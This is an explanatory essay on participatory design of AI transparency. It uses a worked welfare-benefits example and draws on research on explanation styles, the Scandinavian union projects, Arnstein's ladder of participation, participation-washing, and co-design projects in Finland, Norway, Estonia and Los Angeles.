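# Participatory design for AI transparency: how citizens, users and workers shape the explanations AI systems give

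## What can people decide about how an AI system explains itself?

In participatory design, the people who use a technology or live with its effects share in the decisions about its design. Researchers and trade unions in Scandinavia developed the approach in the 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and offices. Its use in AI transparency is more recent and narrower. Here, people help design the information an operator gives out about an AI system: that it exists, what it is for, what data it uses, how it works, who oversees it, and why it produced a certain result for a certain person.

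Much of the interest in this comes from public services, where people can rarely switch to another provider. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes how authorities now use AI in decisions about benefits and to issue parking fines. Many such systems use machine learning. Instead of writing the rules by hand, developers run a program that extracts statistical patterns from past cases, and the resulting model scores new ones. Usually a caseworker uses the software, and the person whose case the model scores, known as the decision subject, never does.

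### Transparency and explanation

Transparency means making information about an AI system available, in any of the respects just listed. An explanation is the part that describes why the system gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. An institution can easily provide some of this information without the rest. A city can publish the purpose, supplier and budget of its parking system without telling a driver why she was fined. A lender can list its reasons for refusing a loan without mentioning that a model produced them.

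Research on AI has focused heavily on explanation. Murray-Rust and colleagues object that most of this work is too technical for lay people, covers the model's inner workings but little of the organisation around it, and gives readers no way to change anything. They borrow the public-administration scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency. An office that opens all its files may be only nominally transparent, because people lack the time or training to use them or because there is so much material that nobody can find the item that matters.

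Explanations also differ in scope. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) separate local explanations, which account for a single output, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over many inputs. They suggest that global explanations mostly suit developers and auditors, and that local ones suit the staff who act on outputs and the people whom those outputs concern. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it fails for anyone who suspects discrimination. A person can read a flawless explanation of her own case without learning whether the model treats people like her worse than others. She needs figures about the whole system, or contact with other people in her position, to find that out.

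### One decision, four explanations

In an invented example, a welfare agency uses a model to choose which benefit applications to investigate. The model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, and the agency flags every application that scores above 0.50. One applicant has recently moved house, and her earnings vary from month to month. Her application scores 0.62.

The agency could send her a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the score. It starts from a base value, here the model's average score across all applications, and adds or subtracts from there:

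0.30 (base) + 0.20 (recent change of address) + 0.15 (varying income) − 0.03 (everything else) = 0.62

SHAP, a widely used method, produces sums of this kind. The applicant can use the list to check the facts. Perhaps she never moved, and the register is wrong. She can also dispute the weights. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), a laboratory study of 19 people, one participant who read about a refused loan accepted that existing debts were relevant but found the penalty for them "kinda out of proportion". The applicant cannot learn from the list why a change of address should count against anyone. Dhar and colleagues point out that SHAP often does not show whether a feature reflects some disparity in the training data. Suppose that poorer tenants move more often and that past investigators looked harder at poorer tenants. The +0.20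 in the applicant's letter would then reflect that history, even though the number looks neutral.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. In this case, without the change of address, the score would have been 0.42 and the agency would not have flagged the application. If the register is wrong, the applicant now knows that correcting this one entry would remove the flag. But the agency chose to cite her address. Her score exceeds the threshold by 0.12, so removing either of the two large contributions would bring it under, and a letter about her income (0.62 − 0.15 = 0.47) would have been equally true. The subtraction works only because the invented model adds up its inputs. Where inputs interact, developers have to run the model again with the altered value.

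Binns and colleagues found that some participants would accept a refusal if the counterfactual pointed to something the person could do, such as asking for a smaller loan. They resented it when the cause was outside the person's control. One participant also worried that people would use such information to game the algorithm, and an agency that looks for fraud will raise the same objection. A counterfactual can also expose a bad model. *Explaining Models* (2019) reports how people judged the fairness of predictions that offenders would commit further crimes. When the counterfactual showed that a different race would have changed the prediction, they reacted more negatively to it than to any other style of explanation, and they were right to trust the model less.

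The agency could instead compare the applicant with a similar applicant who had also moved recently, had equally uneven earnings, and turned out to have been overpaid. She can then argue that her case is different. People tend to dislike this style of explanation. In *Explaining Models*, participants rated it the least fair, partly because the number of matching cases looked too small to justify a decision; one complained of a comparison with "only 22 other identical individuals". An explanation with a low rating may still be sound. If the flag does rest on a few resemblances, the applicant has learned something true that will help her objection.

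The fourth kind of explanation, the process notice, describes the procedure rather than the score. From it, the applicant learns that a model selected her application using the address register and twelve months of income returns, and that a caseworker will decide whether to change the benefit. She also learns that she can object in writing within six weeks, and that a second caseworker will then review the file. The notice doesn't explain why the model selected her, but it is the only one of the four that explains how to complain. With only the other three, she would be better informed but would not know how to contest the decision.

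Binns and colleagues also tested a demographic style, which gave statistics on how people of the same age, sex or occupation had fared. One participant said such a figure "gives you nothing, no information you can do anything with". Their larger experiments make it hard to say which style is best. In the first, they divided 325 people into five groups and showed each group twelve cases with one style of explanation, or with none. The style had little effect on how just the decisions seemed to people, and the scenario mattered far more. Differences between styles appeared mainly in a second experiment, in which 65 people saw several styles applied to the same person. The cases were fictional and always ended badly for the person in them, so the results may not carry over to people whose own money is at stake. The difference between the two experiments still matters for design workshops, because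 participants there usually compare drafts side by side. An applicant sees only one letter, so the preferences found in a workshop may make little difference to how applicants respond.

### A test for meaningful transparency

Murray-Rust and colleagues propose a test that helps to sort these options: transparency is meaningful when an organisation can technically produce it, it connects to the lived experience of the people concerned, and it supports action.

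The first condition can fail in several ways. Sometimes no method exists: the three researchers think it unlikely that anyone will give a precise account of which inputs or parameters led a large language model to choose a particular word. Sometimes privacy law or a supplier's commercial secrecy stands in the way, and sometimes the agency lacks the staff or the skills. (Even a method that runs smoothly may misreport what the model did.)

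Connection to lived experience means that the disclosure deals with things people recognise and care about, in terms they can follow. A developer may treat "varying income" as a statistical feature, but a shift worker knows it comes from her rota and can explain it. This condition also makes the test depend on the audience. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of a freedom-of-information request, which is opaque to many individual citizens but useful to a committed group that knows what to ask for. Likewise, a display written in a doctor's terms may mean little to the patient.

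Action covers more than individual appeals. A disclosure can lead to change because a law or regulator compels the organisation to respond, because its reputation would suffer, or because people can leave for another service, correct their data or help to reshape the service itself. Someone who needs benefits cannot leave, so she has to rely on the other routes. Murray-Rust and colleagues also count it as action when people come to realise that they belong to a group suffering discrimination. None of the four letters above would help people realise this, since each concerns one applicant, but published error rates for tenants and homeowners might.

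The feature attribution and the process notice do well by this standard together, but poorly separately. The test's makers derived it from earlier literature, though, and did not try it on real disclosures. They also left accuracy out of the three conditions, although they quote an older definition, by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, under which information must be "accurate, complete, and representative". An agency could write a letter that the applicant understands and can act on, but that is wrong about why the model flagged her. The test also doesn't specify who judges whether a disclosure passes, and an agency that judges its own letters will probably find them meaningful.

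### The choices that an organisation can share

Before anyone can share such judgements, somebody has to set out the choices. Almost any system involves the same seven, and each has several possible answers in the benefits case.

| Choice | Possible answers for the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Whether to disclose | Tell every applicant about the model, tell only those it flags, or tell nobody |
| What to disclose | The score and threshold, the inputs, error rates for different groups, the supplier's name |
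| To whom | The applicant, her caseworker, a welfare-rights adviser, auditors, the public |
| When | On the application form, at the moment of the flag, or after the investigation |
| In what form | A letter, a chart, an interactive page, a conversation with a caseworker |
| With what recourse | Correction of a record, review by a person, a formal appeal, a right to opt out of the model |
| Who may change these answers later | The agency alone, the agency after consultation, or a joint board that has to agree |

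The answers constrain one another. Dhar and colleagues work through an imaginary hospital model that predicts which heart-failure patients will soon need readmission. Once the designers decide that the explanation is for the clinician, who is busy and used to charts, a bar chart ranking each factor's contribution to the prediction becomes an almost automatic choice. That first decision already excludes the patient, whose health is at stake. The form of the explanation also affects who understands it. Readers need some statistical fluency to follow numbers, while fluent prose reaches more people but can leave them with a false sense of having understood.

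How much a remedy helps depends partly on its timing. Murray-Rust and colleagues favour disclosure close to the decision, because harm can continue while people wait. For recourse, they cite a proposal from K. Drobotowicz's thesis that would let citizens refuse the model's assessment at the outset and have an official handle the case instead, perhaps more slowly.

The last row of the table determines whether people have a say in all the others. Suppose applicants and officials spend months agreeing on a letter that includes the score, the inputs and the right to review. If the agency can drop a paragraph the following year without asking anyone, the applicants have only given advice.

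### The union projects of the 1970s

People fought over that last question well before machine learning was in wide use. In 1970 the congress of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to counteract computer systems that treated human beings as a "programmable production factor". The union won public research money and took its project to the Norwegian Computing Center, where the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard led the work from January 1971. The employers' organisation tried to move the project to a research institute it preferred, but the union refused. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) is partly a first-hand account of these events, since Elgsaas sat on the steering committee.

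The researchers began by studying industrial planning systems and writing papers about them, but Nygaard soon saw that shop stewards would not use the papers. In autumn 1971 the committee therefore redefined a "result" as any union action, supported by the project, that aimed to give members more influence over data processing at work. Local branches at four companies then ran their own investigations, using a textbook the project had written for the purpose.

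In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim and its local union signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement, which gave employees a right to information about data systems and a right to participate in their design, introduction and use. A national framework followed less than a year later. Section 12 of the Working Environment Act of 1977 then required every enterprise in Norway to keep workers informed about systems for planning and control. It also required enterprises to train workers, who "shall take part in designing" the systems. According to a newspaper report of November 1980, *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*, Nygaard told a seminar in Christchurch, New Zealand, that technology agreements covered ninety per cent of Norwegian workplaces. That figure does not show how many systems workers changed.

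Sister projects in Sweden and Denmark also set out to give unions more influence over computers. From 1981, the UTOPIA project went further by having graphical workers help specify new newspaper software. This work led to the idea of mutual learning, in which designers learn how people work and those people learn what the technology could do. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the core principles of the tradition. In the benefits case, the developer does not know what a change of address involves for someone in insecure housing, and the applicant does not know that the agency could show her a counterfactual, so neither can design the letter alone. Co-design, in which professionals and non-professionals design together, uses many of the same techniques. According to the paper, participatory design differs in its commitment to democracy and to strengthening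 the people who take part.

It is debatable how far the union projects lived up to that commitment. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who had worked with nurses on a later project in the same tradition, concluded in *User Participation* (1994) that user participation had done little for democracy in working life. UTOPIA served skilled graphical workers, but it was hard to find any benefit for the women who typed journalists' copy, whose jobs were also at stake. Later projects concentrated on good workshops and tended to neglect the wider organisation, where managers decided whether to adopt the results. Unless managers are willing to do so, Bjerknes and Bratteteig wrote, participation becomes "a nice experiment for those who participated".

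### The ladder of participation

The usual measure of the difference between taking part and deciding comes from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Drawing on American programmes for urban renewal and against poverty, Arnstein arranged participation in eight rungs according to how much power citizens had over the outcome. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" the participants. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people hear, speak and may even sit on committees, but officials keep the right to decide. Most participatory research on AI stops at informing and consulting, according to a review that Elmqvist and colleagues cite. Real power begins at the sixth rung, partnership, where citizens negotiate with officials and neither side can change the ground rules alone. Under delegated power citizens have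 the dominant say over a programme, and under citizen control they run it. For the benefits agency, a letter that allows no reply is informing, a survey about the letter's wording is consultation, and a joint board that must consent before the agency alters the letter is partnership. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, since real programmes might have 150 rungs and neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder also measures only power, and a board of applicants with full control could still approve a letter that other applicants don't understand.

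## Why involve the people affected, and how much power do they get?

There are two main reasons for a welfare agency to share control of its letters with applicants, despite the extra cost and delay. The first is practical. Specialists tend to write explanations for themselves, while people who live with a system know what others in their position need to hear. The second is democratic. People have a right to a say in the systems that govern them, even if their involvement doesn't improve the result. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) found versions of both reasons in earlier writing on participation, from technology design to political theory. A project can aim both to improve its explanations and to give people a say, but these aims call for different processes.

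### Do specialists explain for themselves?

The software designer Alan Cooper wrote that programmers in charge of a design end up building for themselves. To see whether researchers on explanation did the same, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, went through 22 papers from the reading list of a 2017 workshop. Seventeen dealt with explainable AI. Eleven of these cited no experimental research from the social sciences on how people explain things, and only one built its method on such research. Fourteen presented something to evaluate, and ten of those reported no study of human behaviour. This was a light scan, as Miller and colleagues admit, and it is nearly ten years old. But *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also says that most researchers in the wider field relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

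Psychologists have found that a why-question usually contains an unspoken comparison, which those intuitions can miss. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Mr Jones opened the window because he was hot, but that doesn't explain why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. The benefits applicant whose application scored 0.62 may want to know why the agency picked her rather than her neighbour, or why this year rather than last. A developer who can't guess which comparison she has in mind will probably just list the inputs.

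An agency could fix this without sharing any decisions. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers draw on social science and test explanations on people. The agency could read the psychological research, try three letters on two hundred applicants and send the one they understood best. Some of that research also gives reasons not to let recipients choose. People favour simple explanations over more probable ones, and other things matter more to them than whether the cited cause is true. If workshop participants picked the draft they liked best, they could choose a letter that is simple but wrong.

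So the instrumental argument has to rest on the stronger claim that affected people know things that no test of a finished letter would reveal. There is some support for this claim. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which community members discussed AI projects using comics and other prompts. Participants questioned whether the technical problem mattered to society and pointed to structural problems that the developers could not see. A comprehension test can't produce such objections, because it only measures whether people understand the letter, not whether the system is needed.

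It is much less clear whether such insights lead to better systems. Saxena and colleagues see only "limited evidence" that participatory design leads to responsible AI. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, a review of 95 projects, call the link between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, suggest that the measures may be at fault, since benefits such as confidence and shared knowledge build up slowly and cost-benefit analysis tends to miss them. They may be right, but their argument won't help a manager justify a year of workshops over a cheap user test.

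It also matters who benefits from a better result. Delgado and colleagues point out that "better" can mean closer to people's needs or more profit and legitimacy for the designers. Birhane and colleagues recall that large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve their office products and save time and money, which did not require the users who helped to gain anything.

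### A right to a say

The democratic argument starts from the agency's power to stop the applicant's income. Magana Arango and Shilton note a growing recognition that AI systems "make decisions and govern", and that democratic societies therefore need more democratic ways to design and oversee them. On this view, the applicant should have a say whether or not it improves the system, just as a vote counts whether or not it improves public policy.

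The people affected also need real influence over decisions. Data & Society (2023), an American research institute, includes decision-making power in its definition of public participation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places transparency reports without enforceable rights of influence on the middle, tokenistic rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation. By that standard, even a faultless account of an agency's model would not be enough unless applicants also had such rights.

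Birhane and colleagues want more participation in AI, but they argue that some decisions belong to democratic institutions and laws, and that exercises run by companies or parallel bodies cannot replace democratic politics. Taxpayers also have a stake in benefits because they fund them. The legislature writes the rules, and nobody elected the dozen applicants who might sit on a joint board. The difficulty remains even if a panel is chosen to resemble the whole population. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that the appeal of such panels rests on an implausible hope that "we can scrub power relations from democracy".

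The strength of this objection depends on the decision. If the agency raised its threshold from 0.50 to 0.70, it would spare many honest applicants an investigation but miss some overpayments. That trade-off affects everyone who pays for benefits, so elected politicians have a good claim to settle it. But the letter mostly concerns the people who receive it, and without a joint board some official would probably write it alone. The democratic argument is therefore stronger for explanations than for many other parts of an AI system.

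### Where the two arguments part

Suppose the agency tests two drafts of its letter. Eighty out of 100 applicants can work out how to object from draft A, but only 65 can from draft B. A panel of applicants sees these figures and still prefers B, because A describes applicants as "high risk". Someone who wants participation for its results would send A, perhaps after rewording it, while someone who thinks the applicants have a right to decide would send B, since the panel knew that fewer people would understand how to object.

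The agency would also recruit differently depending on whether it wants good results or a legitimate decision. For good results, it needs people with useful knowledge, and it can stop inviting them when they no longer add anything new. For a legitimate decision, it needs to choose participants in a way that other applicants would accept as fair, and participants must keep their say for as long as the system lasts. Delgado and colleagues describe how the traditions differ here. Supporters of deliberation draw a random sample of the population, whereas participatory designers seek out the people the design will affect, often people at the margins. In methods based on social choice theory, many people rank options that experts have usually written in advance.

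The sharpest disagreement is over stand-ins for the people affected. In one education project that Delgado and colleagues found, educators played children. In a project on a health-counselling bot, trained actors played patients. Other teams trained a model on people's stated preferences and let it vote for them. Under the instrumental argument, a stand-in is acceptable if it accurately predicts what the real people would want, but on the democratic view those people have still had no say. It is also doubtful that stand-ins can be accurate. One researcher who modelled people's preferences found that participants changed their priorities as they began to consider other people's needs, which made the job like "trying to hit a moving target".

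### What 80 projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues also examined which kind of process AI projects use. Their framework covers why a project wants participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part, and in what form. They place each of these on a scale from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. The team searched computing conferences for papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system, coded the 80 that qualified, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

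| What happened in the projects | Number out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface, which can include explanations | 80 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model itself, such as its inputs, its objective or its decision threshold | 8 |
| Participants could rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Project leaders chose most of the participants | 74 |
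| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Community members stayed involved throughout | 3 |

Delgado and colleagues conclude that most projects consult people on narrow details. Explanations belong to the one area that was open to participants in every project, which is encouraging for transparency. But people commonly discuss how to present a decision without being able to discuss the decision rule. In the benefits case, applicants would choose the wording of the letter but have no say over the agency's threshold of 0.50.

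The zero that Delgado and colleagues found describes published AI research, and some groups outside it may well have refused a system. The researchers looked only for papers about designing AI systems, so a community that turned AI down at the first meeting would probably not have produced a paper they could find. They also searched mainly computing venues, where charities and public agencies publish less.

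The interviews help to explain the rest. Company researchers had to fit participation to targets set by senior managers. Academics worked to semesters, grants and tenure requirements that left little time for building relationships. One interviewee who worked on social welfare pointed out that children have a stake in the system but cannot legally make decisions. *Going public*, another interview study from 2023, similarly found that participation in commercial AI labs was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power.

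In *Power and Public Participation in AI* (2023), Corbett, Denton and Erete applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and reached much the same result. Most of the work informed or consulted participants, and little of it made them partners or delegated control to them. They also found that many papers make it hard to tell how much power participants had, which is a problem for any review that relies on published papers, including the one by Delgado and colleagues. According to *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), some of the projects that Corbett and colleagues examined tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them, which is close to the rung Arnstein called therapy.

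*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 projects that had a documented way for affected people or front-line staff to influence decisions. Mushkani classed 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultations. He left out user testing without such influence, so many of the projects in the 2023 reviews would not have qualified. The newer figures therefore do not necessarily show rapid progress, and he warns against reading them as a picture of the whole field. As in the earlier work, participants were rarely involved in building the model. He found participation in problem formulation in 85 projects, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in nine.

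Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, call most participatory AI efforts "performative". They cite Delgado and colleagues for the claim that people mainly give input on details, rather than making a new count. The 2023 figures remain the clearest evidence of how much participants decide, although they predate most of today's AI products.

### Participation-washing

A project can also gain from looking more participatory than it is. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. Birhane and colleagues use the term for efforts that are wrongly called participatory, are poorly carried out, or use participants' voices for aims fixed in advance.

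Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work is everywhere in machine learning. People label photographs, solve picture puzzles that keep bots off websites, and correct a system's mistakes, often without pay and sometimes without knowing that they are improving a product. An applicant who answers "Was this letter helpful?" does a little of this work for the agency. In participation as consultation, designers hold short, separate events such as workshops. Some cities require these before they grant a building permit, and experts may then hold them only to meet the requirement and ignore what they hear. Participation as justice means a long partnership based on trust and mutual benefit. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage this, partly because companies want products they can introduce in new places at little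 extra cost, while a partnership needs fresh effort in each place.

Their recommendations follow the same division. Companies should ask people for consent to the work, let them opt out, and pay those who agree. Consultations should fit their setting, and partnerships should be long-term and share knowledge openly. The advice is sensible, but the scheme sorts projects more by the quality of the relationship than by who decides. For example, an agency could work with the same tenants' group for ten years, pay its members well, and still make every final decision itself.

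Even people who run their own project can lose control of what comes out of it, which Birhane and colleagues call co-optation. They discuss Masakhane, an online community in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. Members voted on meeting agendas, supplied and checked the data, and produced benchmarks for translation from English into 39 languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could build products on this work and give nothing back to the speakers, though they do not report that this has happened. Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. To guard against co-optation, they refused to let companies have the recordings and insisted that any technology built on them must primarily benefit Māori.

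Another of their cases, the Data Cards Playbook, concerns transparency directly. It is a set of group activities for documenting datasets, in which participants have fixed roles and clear tasks. They can improve the documentation but have little room to ask what the dataset is for, and someone could still use a well-documented dataset to build a system that targets refugees. Similarly, a welfare agency could invite applicants to perfect its letter and then cite their help to defend the model. A guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, warns that "We consulted the community" can become a reason to deploy a system that the community no longer controls.

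### Is a little participation better than none?

Several of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed thought brief participation was better than none, including one who said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

Modest consultation can change a design, even if the people consulted have no veto. Magana Arango and Shilton describe Project Sepsis, in which clinicians checked how well a model recognised known cases of sepsis and the developers tuned it in response. Nurses also helped to design the interface. Saxena and colleagues point to Boston's *Smart City Playbook*, which officials used to record the changes they made to project plans after hearing from the public.

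Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none, because it can exploit people, strengthen those who already have power, or crowd out something more serious. Which side is right depends on what would have happened otherwise. Two hours with applicants will probably improve a benefits letter that officials would have written alone. But applicants are worse off if a tenants' group was already pressing for a joint board and the agency offers a two-hour workshop to make that demand go away.

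Participation also takes up people's time, since everyone involved has to learn enough to judge the options. One interviewee exaggerated this burden, saying that full participation would mean people coming to the office and making every decision with the team until "they don't have a life to live", which Delgado and colleagues rightly call a straw man. Birhane and colleagues add that the people left out are typically the worst-off, including those who read poorly or have no time to look for such opportunities. A demanding process could therefore leave the joint board to the applicants with the most free time.

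The OECD guest post describes a project in Malawi where researchers from New York University and local partners are building a voice-based system for reporting crises. They want community councils to oversee its data, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payment for participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. Delgado and colleagues ask teams to state at the outset how much authority participants will have, so that nobody takes part under a false impression. They don't claim that every project should aim for community ownership.

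### Questions to ask of any project

Published accounts are often vague about how much power participants had, so readers usually have to work it out themselves. Mushkani proposes that every record of a participatory project state at least when people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision.

1. Who set the question? Lupetti and colleagues observe that designers have often made the main decisions before they meet any participants. If the agency has already signed a contract for the model, the applicants can probably discuss only the letter.
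2. Could participants reject the system? Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that projects should explore alternatives without AI from the start. In a project on transparency, participants should also be free to conclude that no explanation would make this use of a model acceptable.
3. Who had the last word, and for how long? Control often returns to the builders once a system is running. Governments change as well: Magana Arango and Shilton found that Colombia's AI policy website, which had documented a public consultation, went offline when a new administration took over.
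4. Did anything change? The best evidence is a comparison of the drafts before and after, with a list of the requests that the organisation turned down and its reasons. An unchanged draft does not prove that the exercise was a sham, because participants who were free to rewrite the letter may have decided that it was good enough.

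## How do designers and participants make an explanation together?

Most teams that design explanations with the public follow some version of the same seven steps, though few projects complete them all. They choose participants, teach them enough about the system to take part, find out what they want to ask, sketch several formats, build a prototype, test it, and revisit it once the system is in use.

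### An early method, tried on a fitness app

*Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes such a process, developed over six months with Freeletics, whose app computes weekly training plans. Some users believed human coaches wrote the plans, and contacted customer service to ask the coaches for changes. Others got short workouts meant for recovery, but crammed two or three days' training into one session, which can cause injury.

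The method compares mental models, meaning people's working beliefs about how something behaves. It has five stages:

1. **Expert model.** The developers explained the algorithm, and the team reduced it to its main components. Two mattered most. The app puts each athlete in one of nine performance classes by comparing workout times with those of similar athletes, and every plan follows a twelve-week cycle of harder and easier training.
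2. **User model.** The team interviewed 14 users, whom it found in a city park, and had them draw how they thought the app worked. Most guessed that age, sex and past times counted, since the app displayed these. None knew that the times of the last six months determined their class, and they had not heard of the training cycle.
3. **Target model.** Eleven people sorted 19 cards, which described the components in more or less detail, by how much they wanted to know each thing. The four most popular cards were all detailed ones.
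4. **Prototypes.** Researchers and employees sketched ideas, voted on them and built two clickable versions of the app.
5. **Evaluation.** Sixteen users each tried one version and answered questions about it. Fifteen were right or mostly right about the training cycle, and 14 about the performance classes.

The test came straight after people saw the explanations, so it doesn't show what they would remember a month later. But comparing models has an advantage over asking people what they want, because none of the 14 could have requested an explanation of a training cycle they had never heard of. Similarly, a benefits applicant who assumes that a neighbour reported her won't ask about the address register.

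Users of the app had less power than the word "participatory" suggests, and their role counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. They influenced what the team explained, but the team decided the final list and could add components no user had asked for. It could also leave things out of the expert model to protect the company's intellectual property. Users took no part in the design sessions of the fourth stage, apart from some informal tests.

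### Four projects on public problems

Later teams have applied parts of this sequence to higher-stakes systems. Drobotowicz, Kauppinen and Kujala (2021), in *Trustworthy AI Services in the Public Sector*, asked residents of Finland what they would want to know about four fictional services, one of which looked for fraud in social insurance. Schmager, Gupta and colleagues, in *Designing for AI Transparency in Public Services*, built a prototype with a Norwegian welfare agency (NAV, according to the University of Agder) that wants to predict how long people will be on sick leave. The prediction would help a caseworker decide whether to hold a follow-up meeting that the law otherwise requires.

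*Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that University of Augsburg researchers ran in Estonia with employment consultants who already use OTT, a tool that estimates whether an unemployed person will find a job within 180 days. *Community-Led AI Integration for Wildfire Risk Assessment* (Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned app that residents in Los Angeles could use to scan their property and receive a fire-risk score.

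| Project | Who took part | What the team carried out | What it did not do, or only planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Drobotowicz and colleagues | 21 interviewees and 8 workshop participants, 6 of whom did both | Interviews, a two-hour workshop and a list of 27 questions | A prototype; a trial on a real service |
| Norway, Schmager and colleagues | 28 people aged 18 to 65 | An interactive prototype, which participants tried while thinking aloud | A trial on participants' own sick-leave cases |
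| Estonia, Weitz and colleagues | 5 consultants, with 5 researchers | A one-day workshop and two paper prototypes | Changes to the OTT software |
| Los Angeles, Hosseini and colleagues | 7 people at an online town hall; 28 survey responses, including theirs | The first two of six stages, with simulated scores | Explanation personas, co-design, testing, governance and the model itself |

None of the four teams reports giving participants any power to make an operator adopt what they had asked for.

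### Choosing participants

This step should produce a list of the people whose knowledge or consent the project needs, but teams often recruit whoever is easiest to reach. These tend to be educated people or the system's direct users. In Finland, all eight workshop participants had a university degree, and four of the 21 interviewees worked in AI. The Estonian workshop included the consultants but not the unemployed people whose prospects OTT predicts. The consultants cared a great deal about their clients, but they still viewed explanations from the position of someone who has to run a meeting. Weitz and colleagues recommend inviting clients next time.

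Disabled people are missing even more often. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users and found only one that included people who reported a visual impairment. Including them can be hard. Ten people with sight loss signed up for the team's own co-design session, but only four came, and one of those had to leave because of technical trouble.

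A team also has to decide whether to keep the same participants throughout. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026), in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, recruited new participants for each of three workshops on AI agents. This brought in a wider range of views, but the people who made the first designs never heard what later participants thought of them. For testing, though, Eiband and colleagues advise against using the people who chose a prototype's content, because they have already seen the explanations. A benefits agency could therefore keep one group of applicants for the design decisions and recruit others for each test.

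### Teaching without steering

Participants need some idea of what the system does before they can discuss how to explain it. The Los Angeles team prepared a plain-language guide, a diagram of the planned system and a set of scenario cards. The cards illustrated wildfire conditions, and residents used them to look at simulated risk scores, reasons for a score, ranges of uncertainty and suggestions for reducing the risk. This let residents react to something concrete before anyone had spent money on building a model.

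Whoever teaches participants about AI also influences their answers. Schneiders and colleagues opened two workshops with a short introduction to AI and admit that computer scientists could not give a neutral one. In Estonia the consultants lacked words for their problems with OTT, so the researchers offered them five: explainability, trust, fairness, control and ethics. The discussion became livelier, but it is hard to know which of these topics the consultants would have raised themselves. If participants are taught nothing, however, they may not raise problems they haven't heard of. In Finland few interviewees brought up biased data, possibly because most of them didn't know about the problem.

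One remedy is to record when each idea comes up. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), a study with educators, did this, which let the researchers separate people's initial concerns from their reactions to the example they had been shown. Another remedy is to let participants do the work before anyone briefs them on it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. They listed what help they needed only afterwards, and in a second session they drew their ideal screen on paper. An agency could likewise give caseworkers a set of flagged applications and a time limit before asking what help they need.

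### Finding out what people want to ask

The usual aid for this step is a question bank, a catalogue of things people ask about AI systems. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled the best-known one. They started from the explanation methods that existed, worked out which questions each could answer, and added questions about the model's data, output and performance. They then discussed the list with 20 designers at IBM and extended it. It has nine main categories, which look like this in the benefits example:

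| Category | A question about the benefits model | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which past cases did the model learn from? | A description of the data |
| Output | What does a score of 0.62 mean? | The threshold, and what happens above it |
| Performance | How often does it flag honest people? | Error rates |
| How | How does it score applications in general? | A ranking of inputs over all cases, or simple rules that approximate the model |
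| Why | Why did it flag me? | A feature attribution |
| Why not | Why did it not pass me like my neighbour? | A counterfactual |
| What if | What if my earnings had been steady? | A new run with that input altered |
| How to be that | What would bring me below 0.50? | The smallest change that does so |
| How to still be this | How much can my earnings vary before it flags me? (from an applicant who passed) | The range that leaves the result unchanged |

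The table helps designers turn a vague wish for transparency into a choice of method. In a later version of the approach, which Weitz and colleagues followed, designers collect users' questions, sort them into the categories and derive requirements from them. The Estonian consultants' questions fell into only three categories: why, how to be that, and how the tool works in general. So they wanted reasons for each prediction, suggestions for the client and some training, and did not need the other six kinds of answer.

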